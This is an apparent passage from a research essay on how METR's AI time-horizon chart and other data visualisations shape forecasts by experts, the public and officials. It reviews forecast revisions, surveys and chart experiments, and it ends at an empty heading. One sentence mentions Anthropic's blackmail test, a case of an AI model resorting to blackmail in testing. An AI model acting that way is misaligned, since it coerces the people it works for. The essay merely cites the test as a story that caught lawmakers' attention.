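A simplified calculation suggests how much each change mattered. It assumes that the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles at a constant rate, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three years of work then takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. The faster doubling time would then account for about 18 of the 24 months saved, or three-quarters. The project's own model is more complicated and allows AI to speed up AI research, so its split may differ. But Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, and the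 update mentions no change to Lifland's requirement.

This is better evidence than most stated reasons because the horizon is an input to a published model. Anyone can enter a longer doubling time on the project's website and see the forecast date get later. But the forecasters choose the inputs, and someone who has spent months watching coding agents improve may find a short doubling time easier to accept. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention that Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and that some researchers they respect at AI companies expected automated AI research even sooner than they did.

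Other forecasters reacted to the same data. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* cites METR's 2025 doubling time of roughly 3.5 months as one reason for an earlier date, along with models that beat the author's expectations and demonstrations of AI completing very large software projects. In February 2026 METR published a simpler timelines model by Thomas Kwa, a lead author of its original time-horizon paper. Kwa predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. His milestone differs from the AI Futures Project's, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but evidently not everyone who knows the chart well expects automation before 2030.

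By August the AI Futures Project trusted the chart less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what horizon would let a company replace its engineers, or whether any finite horizon would, and that forecasters disagreed strongly about how much faster than a steady exponential horizons would grow. They added two other forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

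The project made its largest revision in November, after METR published a different kind of trend on the 5th in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

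Five days later the AI Futures Project published an update with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's median forecast for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The team said many things had influenced it, but METR's report was "the single biggest source".

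This is the strongest case of trend data changing a belief outside an experiment, because the forecasters' dates were recorded before and after, the revision came five days after the report, and the forecasters named the cause themselves. It is less clear whether the trend or METR's reputation persuaded them. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment.

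*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in a document released with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz asks why people needed three METR researchers before they would believe what the companies said about themselves. One answer is that an independent source deserves more weight. Another is that METR's data included unreleased models, while anyone who looked only at public ones could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos.

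The revision also shows that forecasters can change their beliefs about timing without changing their policy preferences to match. The AI Futures Project called for an urgent pause or slowdown in its November update, but it had already published proposals for pacing American AI development in August. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, about six weeks before his group announced its new dates.

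### Forecasting the chart itself

Lifland and Kokotajlo are unusually committed to following AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel how long METR's best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

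| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | Doubling time this implies | Median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours | Change in expected impact of AI since mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | +0.39 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | +0.07 |

There were 8.4 months left in the year. If the horizon doubled every 4.2 months, close to the rate for recent models, it would double twice and reach 6 hours. All three medians are far below that. The experts' median matches a doubling time of seven months, the average given in official reports that winter. The experts may have used that average, or known the faster rate and expected it to slow down. They may also have doubted that METR would measure the best models in time, since METR warns that it can take a while to test new releases and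 may skip some.

The forecasts soon looked too low. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than the public expected for the whole year. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose no more than about another 10% in the more than seven months left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had said of an earlier round that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

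Without a comparison group, we can't tell from this how the chart affected the panel's beliefs. The Institute prints historical baselines and background material with the questions in its reports, so respondents probably saw the latest value and some of the history. The Institute could still use the timing of the Mythos result to learn something, by comparing forecasts submitted before 8 May with later ones. Only the last few days of answers would be useful, and people who answer late may differ from those who answer early. The Institute doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

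The last column of the table shows how panelists' views changed over nine months on a broader question, AI's likely impact by 2040. They rated it on the Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most people's ratings changed little, with about 74% staying within one level of their first answer, 15% rising by more than one and 11% falling by more than one. The longest 50% time horizon METR measured grew from about two hours to about 12 over roughly the same period, but many other signs of progress also grew, so we can't tell from the averages how much, if at all, METR's results affected the ratings.

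The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Institute defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters thought there was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The Institute reports no earlier answers to this question, so we can't tell whether their forecasts had changed.

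The answers are also harder to interpret because the question asked respondents to predict what other panelists would say. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the Institute for using such questions. A commenter replied that researchers often ask them because people answer more honestly about others than about themselves. Either way, the experts' median date for eight-hour software tasks is 20 years earlier than their median date for AGI, so they could be right about the chart and still see little reason to expect AGI soon.

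Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap between forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of everything else. It analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, saw current benchmark scores and predicted the scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They did worst on a cybersecurity benchmark, forecasting 62% when the actual score was 82%, apparently in part because some had not extended the existing trend.

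Even so, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, which suggests that people can agree on where a trend is going and still disagree about what it means. The respondents also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual share was about 0.6%.

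### Forecasts that suppose the evidence has arrived

Researchers can also ask people how a future result would change their forecasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports an August 2025 pilot study in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters gave such conditional forecasts. They forecast whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which treats an improvement in algorithms as equal to the extra computing power needed for the same gain.

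At first, the experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. They then had to suppose that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Judging by the change in odds, the superforecasters treated the result as 2.5 times as likely with the acceleration as without it, while the experts treated it as almost equally likely either way.

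The experts may have already expected AI to do such projects, so supposing that it could would have told them little. Both groups reasoned this way about another hypothetical result, in which AI beat people on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks. Many of them already expected this by 2027, so they thought it would tell them little about the chance of acceleration. The experts may also have thought that month-long projects were a poor guide to acceleration. There were only eight experts, and their median depends on the middle two answers, so it could have stayed the same while other answers changed.

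The superforecasters and experts agreed about the speed of progress but not about the danger. The superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, a median probability below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. Both groups raised these figures when they supposed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained.

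A conditional forecast shows how informative a person expects a result to be, which may differ from how they react when it arrives. The pilot's participants had to accept that AI had done the month-long projects, but a reader of a real chart can question the tasks, the human timings or the publisher's motives, as Witkin did with METR's chart. People may also overestimate how willing they are to change their minds. To check, METR would have to question the same participants again after a real result, and it doesn't appear to have done so.

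### Experts with randomly chosen readings

Lifland can report his forecast date before and after METR's November assessment, but nobody can observe what it would have been without the assessment. Another week of using the latest models might also have changed it, and ruling that out would require a randomised experiment.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the closest thing to such an experiment with AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Each received one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, was the baseline. Before and after reading, respondents rated nine statements,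 such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", on a five-point scale.

Concern about AI risk rose slightly, but the changes weren't statistically significant, and the four readings had similar effects. The study was too small to support Field's suggestion that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist new arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per group. By the formula given earlier, the smallest effect the study would usually detect is 0.84 standard deviations, about one full point on the five-point scale. Asking people twice removes some noise, and if their two answers were closely correlated (0.8), the figure would fall to about 0.6 of a point. That is still a large change to expect from a reading of less than five minutes, especially among people who work on AI.

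No group saw a trend chart by itself, but some respondents objected to arguments from trends. One complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph/set of datapoints" and compared this to using Moore's law to predict impossibly small transistors. Another objected to reasoning from "OOM-level improvements" (tenfold increases) and compared it to Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Both were probably responding to Aschenbrenner, whose essay relies heavily on such trends. They understood the argument but rejected its main assumption, that the trend would continue, so another data point on the same trend might not have persuaded them.

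## Experiments on charts, tables and text

Researchers have apparently not tested AI trend charts, but they have tested charts about other subjects, including global temperatures, jobs and mass shootings. Some studies compared a chart with the same figures in a paragraph or table.

### A line graph and a paragraph

Nyhan and Reifler ran one such comparison in summer 2011 (*The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, 2017). They surveyed about 360 Americans who identified as Republicans, the group most likely to hold mistaken beliefs about global warming. Some saw a line graph of global average temperature from 1940 to 2010, adapted from a NASA press release. Others read a paragraph describing the same data, and a control group got neither. Everyone then said whether temperatures had risen, fallen or stayed about the same over the previous 30 years.

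In the control group, 35% of strong Republicans and 49% of less committed Republicans wrongly said that temperatures had fallen or stayed the same. Among those who saw the graph, the shares were 12% and 10%. The paragraph had no statistically significant effect, and the graph reduced wrong answers more than the paragraph did in both groups of Republicans. People spent about as long on the paragraph as on the graph and remembered it about as well, so they hadn't skipped it.

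This is good evidence that the graph works but weaker evidence that text doesn't. Nyhan and Reifler were also testing a psychological exercise, so they divided their respondents into six groups of only about 60 people each. Groups of that size would usually be enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation or more, but a modest effect from the paragraph of text could easily have gone unnoticed.

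The graph's effect on a broader belief is also less certain. Among less committed Republicans, 65% of the control group called global warming an unproven theory, compared with 41% of those who saw the graph. Among strong Republicans, the shares were 50% and 48%. But Nyhan and Reifler couldn't establish statistically that strong and less committed Republicans had reacted differently, or show that the graph outperformed the paragraph on this question.

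Two earlier experiments compared people who saw a graph with people who were given no information. In one, 1,000 Americans were asked in October 2008 whether insurgent attacks in Iraq had gone up or down after the United States sent more troops, a policy known as the surge. Attacks had fallen sharply. Among people who wanted the United States to withdraw from Iraq, 56% of those given no information said attacks had risen or stayed the same, compared with 33% of those who saw a graph of the decline.

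The other experiment, in February 2011, was about jobs under President Obama. The graph showed employment rising from 129.3 million to 130.3 million in a year. Among people who disapproved of Obama's economic record and considered the economy the most important issue, 93% of those who saw no graph wrongly said that the number of jobs had fallen or stayed the same. The results imply that this fell to roughly one in five among those who saw the graph. But the increase was only 0.8%, so answering "about the same" wasn't absurd. People may have learned from the graph that the number had risen, or that a rise of that size was supposed to count as an increase.

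Some of the wrong answers may not have been sincere. In the psychological exercise, people wrote about a time when one of their values made them feel good about themselves. Among supporters of withdrawal who saw no graph, the exercise reduced wrong answers about Iraq from 56% to 40%, although it didn't mention Iraq. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that some people already half knew the truth and found it uncomfortable to admit. This explanation is tentative because the exercise had inconsistent effects across the three experiments. If it is correct, a chart can change what people are willing to say as well as what they know.

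### Tables, and people with strong opinions

In 2014, Pandey, Manivannan and colleagues showed some participants statistics in bar or line charts and others statistics in tables. They expected the charts to be more persuasive, a hypothesis Fratamico set out in a seminar presentation, *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (2014).

According to the summary in *When do data visualizations persuade?* (Markant, Rogha and colleagues, 2023), messages with statistics changed attitudes more among people who started with no strong view, and charts persuaded those people more than tables did.

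Pandey and colleagues couldn't say why charts had the advantage. Charts may have given readers more information, or the medium itself may have impressed them. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, a replication study on a related question, is similarly cautious. Someone who trusts the METR chart because it looks scientific has changed a belief without weighing the evidence, but a survey would count that person together with someone who had studied the data.

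Markant and colleagues looked more closely at people whose opinions conflict with the data. They showed participants six scatterplots of real data on COVID-19 vaccination and six on labour unions. Each dot in a scatterplot represents one case, and its position gives two measurements. Someone opposed to vaccination, for example, might believe that deaths rise with vaccination rates and then see a plot in which they fall. Participants gave their beliefs about each relationship before and after seeing the data, and rated their overall position on the topic from extremely against to extremely in favour.

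Beliefs about the relationships shifted, but less among people with a strong attitude that the data contradicted. Overall attitudes did not change. Markant and colleagues recognise that people whose beliefs shifted little may have been protecting an opinion or may already have known more about the topic.

The plots also varied in how they showed uncertainty. Some participants saw a single line of best fit, while others saw a range of lines compatible with the data, either all at once or one after another in an animation. Strong attitudes limited belief change more when the plot showed this range. Perhaps people who disliked the conclusion took the uncertainty as a reason to discount it.

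Leaving out the uncertainty would be a poor remedy. On average, stating it numerically seems to reduce people's trust only slightly, as van der Bles and colleagues found in five experiments cited by Markant and colleagues.

### The lake that stopped freezing

A chart's designer also chooses which data to plot, and that choice can matter even when the alternatives describe the same trend. Grace Liu came across an example as an undergraduate in Princeton, New Jersey, which had escaped the floods and wildfires that make climate change obvious elsewhere. Long-time residents told her about skating on Lake Carnegie, which had not frozen over for several years, and the local newspaper's archives showed that skating had declined over the past century.

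Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) ran a series of experiments with 799 people for *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Each participant saw one of two charts for a fictional town. One plotted each year's winter temperature, and the other showed only whether the lake had frozen that year. The researchers generated both data sets to correlate equally strongly with time. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, and how much the temperature and the frequency of freezing had each changed.

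People who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher than people who saw the temperature chart (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings follow a bell curve, about two in three people in the lake group gave a higher rating than the average person in the temperature group. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the work, reports that the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The results were similar with real records of lakes and temperatures.

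Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. To test this, they showed about 400 more people one of the two charts each and asked whether they noticed a shift in the data, and in which year the biggest one happened. People who saw the lake chart were more likely to report a shift and agreed more closely on the year of the biggest one.

Steady warming can look abrupt. Suppose a town's average winter temperature rises by 0.05°C a year, from −2°C to +2°C over 80 years. Individual winters vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1°C, and the town's lake freezes in any winter below 0°C. The chance of a freeze is 98% at the start, 84% after 20 years, 50% after 40, 16% after 60 and 2% after 80. It falls by 14 percentage points in the first 20 years and by 34 in each of the next two 20-year periods.

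In such a town, someone who picked the middle of the lake chart as the time of greatest change would be right about the lake, but would be wrong to conclude that the climate itself had jumped. So part of the apparent illusion may be an accurate reading of what happens near a threshold.

The follow-up experiment shows that people see a shift in yes-or-no data. It is less clear whether seeing the shift raised their ratings of climate impact, because Liu and colleagues varied which chart people saw, not whether they perceived a shift. They accept that emotion and ease of reading could also play a part. Losing a place to skate is plainly a loss, but a slightly warmer average may not feel like one. Emotion could also explain why the lake group overrated the temperature change relative to the other group, if people who felt sorry about the lake judged everything about the climate more severely.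 A researcher could test this by plotting a yes-or-no fact that nobody cares about, such as whether the winter average passed an arbitrary temperature.

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told the news site Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." Both charts are accurate, and showing a town what it has lost is a fair way to describe a warmer climate. But the two groups judged equivalent trends differently, and the comparison doesn't show which group judged them more accurately. People who worry more because they see a jump that never happened may end up with a more appropriate level of concern but a worse understanding of the trend.

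### Titles, labels and emotion

Most readers see a chart with a title and often a note beside the line. *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (Stokes, Xiong Bearfield and Hearst, 2024) tested whether such text changes what people expect to happen next. In the first study, 640 people saw a bar chart or a line chart of two competing groups, Blue and Green. Blue was ahead throughout, but Green was steadily catching up. Earlier research had found that people split almost evenly over which group will win.

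Stokes and colleagues added titles or notes that favoured one side to charts. People's predictions leaned towards that side in only about half of the comparisons, and then only slightly. But readers consistently noticed which side the text favoured and attributed the preference to the chart's author. A second study used wording that ranged from neutral to heavily slanted, and the stronger wording didn't make people more confident in the predicted outcome. In both studies, people whose prediction disagreed with the text judged the author to be more biased.

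Text has a clearer influence on what people say a chart shows. In *Striking a Balance*, Stokes, Setlur and colleagues (2022) asked 302 people to write down what they took from line charts. Readers mentioned statistics and comparisons more often when the text described them. In *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 papers on text in charts. The review includes work by Kong and colleagues in which more people took the main message from the title, even a slanted one, than from the data. An adviser might therefore repeat a chart's title in a briefing without changing their own forecast.

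Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2026), in *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text*, measured both emotion and policy views. They showed 800 Americans the same bar charts of deaths and incidents in US mass shootings from 2001 to 2024. One group saw a title giving the total number of deaths. A second group saw the same title plus a label marking the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The third group saw the label and a title about the 19 children who died there.

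On average, people felt worse after seeing any of the charts. Ratings on a nine-point scale of emotion fell by 1.77 points with the title about the children, 1.28 with the total alone and 1.21 with the total and the label. But support for stricter gun laws afterwards was almost the same across the charts. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.11 with the title about the children and 4.06 with either version of the other title, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The intervals around these averages are narrow, and the study would usually have detected a difference of about a tenth of a point.

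Talkad Sukumar and colleagues did find a small indirect effect, in which the title about the children made people feel worse and people who felt worse became more supportive of gun control. The effect was 0.013 points, equivalent to one person in 77 moving up one step on the scale. People were randomly assigned a title but not an emotion, so something else could explain the link between feeling worse and supporting gun control. Every group also saw the shooting data, so the experiment can compare the titles but can't show how much the charts themselves changed anyone's support.

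### From facts to policies

A dash in the table means that the researchers did not report the outcome.

| Experiment | Factual belief | Perceived impact or risk | Attitude or policy preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and Reifler, temperature graph against control | Wrong answers down by 23 points among strong Republicans and 39 among others | – | – |
| Pandey and colleagues, charts against tables | – | – | Charts did better among people without strong views |
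| Markant and colleagues, before and after scatterplots | Changed, but less against a strong attitude | – | No systematic change |
| Liu and colleagues, lake chart against temperature chart | Temperature change judged larger | Up by 0.40 standard deviations | – |
| Stokes and colleagues, charts with different text | Predictions changed little | – | – |
| Talkad Sukumar and colleagues, three framings | – | – | No significant difference |

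Charts changed factual beliefs more readily than they changed attitudes or policy preferences. But none of these experiments measured all three outcomes in the same people, and they covered different topics. Many Americans had settled views on guns and vaccines long before they took part, so those topics are a hard test of whether charts can change people's views.

Charts can also change attitudes, and Pandey and colleagues found that they can do so when people have no strong view. Markant and colleagues cite work by Heyer and colleagues in which charts combined with a narrative changed attitudes more than text did. They also cite a study by Liem and colleagues that found small effects on views about immigration. The evidence on risk is weaker, because Liu and colleagues asked how much climate change had already affected a town, and a person can think past damage was serious without expecting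 much more of it.

The experiments give almost no information about how long the effects last. None of the researchers appears to have interviewed participants again days or weeks later. The first study of chart text took three minutes and the one on mass shootings about six. Wrong answers about temperatures may have dropped so much partly because participants had the graph fresh in their memory. Markant and colleagues call for research on whether charts change views and behaviour in the longer term.

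### Applying the results to AI charts

The graphs of temperatures, attacks and jobs corrected people who were wrong about the direction of a trend, which is fairly direct evidence that a chart of AI progress would do the same. But many people were wrong about those trends, whereas most people probably already know that AI is improving. If only 5% of readers think otherwise, the chart can reduce wrong answers about direction by at most five percentage points. People disagree about how fast AI is improving and what will follow from it, and Nyhan and Reifler's questions about whether something had gone up or down don't cover either.

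The units also differ. Most people understand a job or a frozen lake without explanation, but even journalists have misread METR's time horizons. A reader who makes the same mistake might change their beliefs a lot and end up further from the truth. We can't estimate from the graph experiments how often this would happen.

The two studies of prior attitudes suggest that AI charts could have an advantage, because data change people's views more when those views are weak. This assumes that views on AI are weak enough, which is a guess. Voters don't yet divide over AI as they do over guns, but members of Congress were already repeating familiar party lines on AI regulation in 2025, and some workers have strong opinions about AI and their own jobs. Weakly held views may also change back easily.

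Disputed data probably reduce a chart's effect, though this is partly a guess. The graphs of jobs and temperatures used well-established official records, and participants apparently saw no rebuttal. METR's chart, by contrast, has very wide error bars and well-informed critics. Markant and colleagues' results suggest that showing the error bars would give sceptical readers more reason to keep their views, which may be the right response to an estimate as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. A dramatic title probably wouldn't compensate. Stokes and colleagues' results suggest that it would hardly change readers' forecasts, and that readers who disagreed with it would think the author biased.

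The evidence on extrapolation is the weakest. Stokes and colleagues asked people to predict a winner from two visible lines, which is much easier than extending a doubling trend by four years. Padilla and colleagues ran the closest experiments to a test of charts that draw the extension for the reader. Their two experiments, described by Markant and colleagues, used official COVID-19 forecasts. Perceived risk depended partly on whether the chart used cumulative totals and on how many forecasting models it displayed. By analogy, an AI chart with several possible future lines might affect readers differently from one with a single line, but nobody seems to have tested this.

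A chart modeled on the lake experiments could show whether the best AI model each year could do one particular job. METR's records of successes and failures already contain this kind of data. Exponential growth on a logarithmic axis looks as gradual as the temperature line did, and a yes-or-no chart might make the same progress more striking.

Kwa and colleagues' curve implies that steady growth would look fairly abrupt on such a chart. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the curve is symmetrical, so the horizon has to grow 16- to 36-fold for the success rate on one task to rise from 20% to 80%. That growth takes four to five doublings, which last 28 to 36 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 16 to 21 months if it doubles every four.

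A designer could choose among thousands of AI tasks, whereas a town usually has one lake that people care about. GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length, so two honest designers could pick equally long tasks and show opposite results. Few readers would care as much about the input files of a molecular simulation as Princeton's residents did about skating. If much of the lake effect came from emotion, it would be smaller for a task like that and might be larger for one that resembles the reader's own job. A small experiment could test this, since about 100 people per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Liu and colleagues found.

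## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence

Officials read evidence as part of their job, often with help from staff, so experiments on the public are an uncertain guide to how they react. The closest experiment to a test of AI trend data on lawmakers is Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly assigned whether an email contained a story, expert information or, in the control group, background on the think tank. They also randomized whether it stressed technological competition or ethics. In their summary, reposted by The Living Library, they mention stories about growing US-China competition and about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

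Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether offices clicked on links to further material and whether they registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. If 10% of the control offices had engaged, for example, the figures would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. With three groups of equal size, the study would usually detect a gap between groups only if it was about 2.7 percentage points or more, so it can't show which kind of message works better. It does suggest that legislators don't ignore technical material on AI.

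Clicking on a link shows that someone in the office wanted to know more, but that person may have been an assistant, and may have been looking for something to argue against. Schiff and Schiff measured exposure to the material, but not what anyone believed after reading it. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which fits the idea that information is most useful to newcomers, but those states may differ in other ways too.

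The emails went out before METR published its chart. A doubling time would count as expert information, and Anthropic's blackmail test, which caught House members' attention, would count as a story. On this evidence, an advocate who emails the chart to legislators has a reasonable chance of getting them to open it. We have to rely on experiments on other subjects to learn what happens after that.

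### What Brazilian mayors did with research

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied officials' interest in research, then their beliefs, and then their policies. In 2017 and 2018 they recruited 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality, and could then bid for the result of a randomised trial of such a programme in Jamaica, Colombia or the United States.

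The officials bid with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% offered something. They offered about 9% more for results from trials with large samples. They were bidding their own tickets rather than the municipality's money, but the bids suggest that officials want to know what works when the answer is easy to get.

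The price was usually zero, so most officials saw a result whatever they had bid. In their new estimates, they gave about two-thirds of the weight to their earlier belief and one-third to the trial. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read that a trial found 0.1 would move to about 0.3. The officials didn't discount disappointing results or favour results that confirmed their views. They gave a second trial about 30% less weight than the first, which is sensible because they already knew something about the evidence.

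Officials' responses varied widely around these averages. About 28% didn't change their estimates, 15% moved them away from the trial's result and 13% moved them past it. Some of this variation is due to rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

They also took too little account of sample size. The Colombian trial had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. In a simple Bayesian model, the weight they put on a trial relative to their prior belief should therefore have been about 11 times as high for the Colombian trial, but it was only 1.8 times as high.

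In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether research changes policy. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 38% of those invited came. The presenter described trials showing that such letters work. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later.

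In the control group, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that the mayors were trying to please the researchers. Attendance also brought people's estimates of the reminders' effect on tax compliance closer to the 12% presented in the session, cutting the average distance from about 7 points to 5.6. Tax officials' estimates moved closer to 12% as well, presumably because the mayors had passed the information on.

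This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that research can change both what officials believe and what they do. It is less clear that the mayors were persuaded by the numbers. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, and that a recommendation without evidence from the same presenter might have worked as well. The session probably did more than remind mayors that tax collection matters, because the study found no increase in another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying.

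### Neglected uncertainty and missing error bars

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at uncertainty by surveying about 400 people, mostly at the workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid-agency staff or researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw two hypothetical study results, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than respondents had expected, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

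People gave more weight to good news than to bad news. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the results and 1 means adopting them completely, the difference was 0.17 among people whose answers were roughly within that range. Among those strictly within it, the difference was 0.08 and not statistically significant. The Brazilian officials, who saw results from real trials, showed no such bias, so the bias may depend on the setting.

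It isn't obvious what would count as good news on an AI trend chart. A steeper line might please an official who hopes for economic growth and worry one who fears cyberattacks. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, good news was also always a higher number, so people may have been responding to the size of the number as much as to their hopes.

Respondents also adjusted too little to the width of the intervals. The estimate is noisy and was significant in only one of Vivalt and Coville's three main tests, but the Brazilian officials made a similar mistake with sample sizes, which makes the finding more believable. In a simulation based on their results, Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six studies a typical respondent's 95% range for the programme's effect would be 2.2 percentage points wide, when it should be 3.2. The policymakers were also more certain than the researchers to begin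 with, although they knew less about the programmes.

Respondents took some account of uncertainty. When they helped to divide a small amount of real money between programmes, those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and gave further research 5.7 points more.

Nobody in these experiments saw an AI chart, so applying the findings to METR's chart is an inference. Suppose an official thinks the best AI model has a 50% horizon of six hours, and is 95% sure the true figure is between three and 12. She then sees METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If we count in doublings and treat that interval as symmetrical, she should give the new estimate just under a quarter of the weight and move to about seven hours. If she assumes the estimate is as precise as METR's estimates for earlier models, whose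 intervals spanned a factor of about four, she will move to 8.5 hours. If the chart has no error bars, as in some official reports, and she treats the estimate as exact, she will move to 12 hours.

Leaving out the error bars therefore makes an existing weakness worse, and restoring them would probably correct only part of it. The mistake matters more for the newest point, which is usually the one in the news, than for the long-run trend, which rests on many models.

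Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. METR might get a similar effect by noting how few tasks an estimate depends on. An official may learn more from Becker's remark that a single task could have changed the estimate from 14 and a half hours to eight or 20 hours than from a long error bar.

Officials can also underreact to the size of an effect. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) studied how much US officials value programmes with different impacts. Their sample was 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. The officials valued a programme about 3.3% more when its impact was 10% greater, a sensitivity of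 0.33. If the same rate holds for larger differences, they would value a programme with twice the impact only about 26% more.

Toma and Bell then tested two aids, one that showed programmes side by side and one that combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. Together the aids raised officials' sensitivity by 0.20, which implies a premium of about 44% for doubled impact. Members of the public started lower, at 0.21, and the side-by-side view added 0.25 while the combined figure added 0.17, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*. Officials who said they had experience with evaluation were no more sensitive than the others, so familiarity with evidence apparently did not make up for an unclear layout.

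By analogy, an official who hears that a time horizon has doubled may not think much has changed. A side-by-side list of the tasks that last year's and this year's best models could do might make the difference easier to judge. But Toma and Bell's respondents also became more certain of their assessments when they had the aids, which is a drawback when the estimate is as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6.

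### Danish councillors and a contested subject

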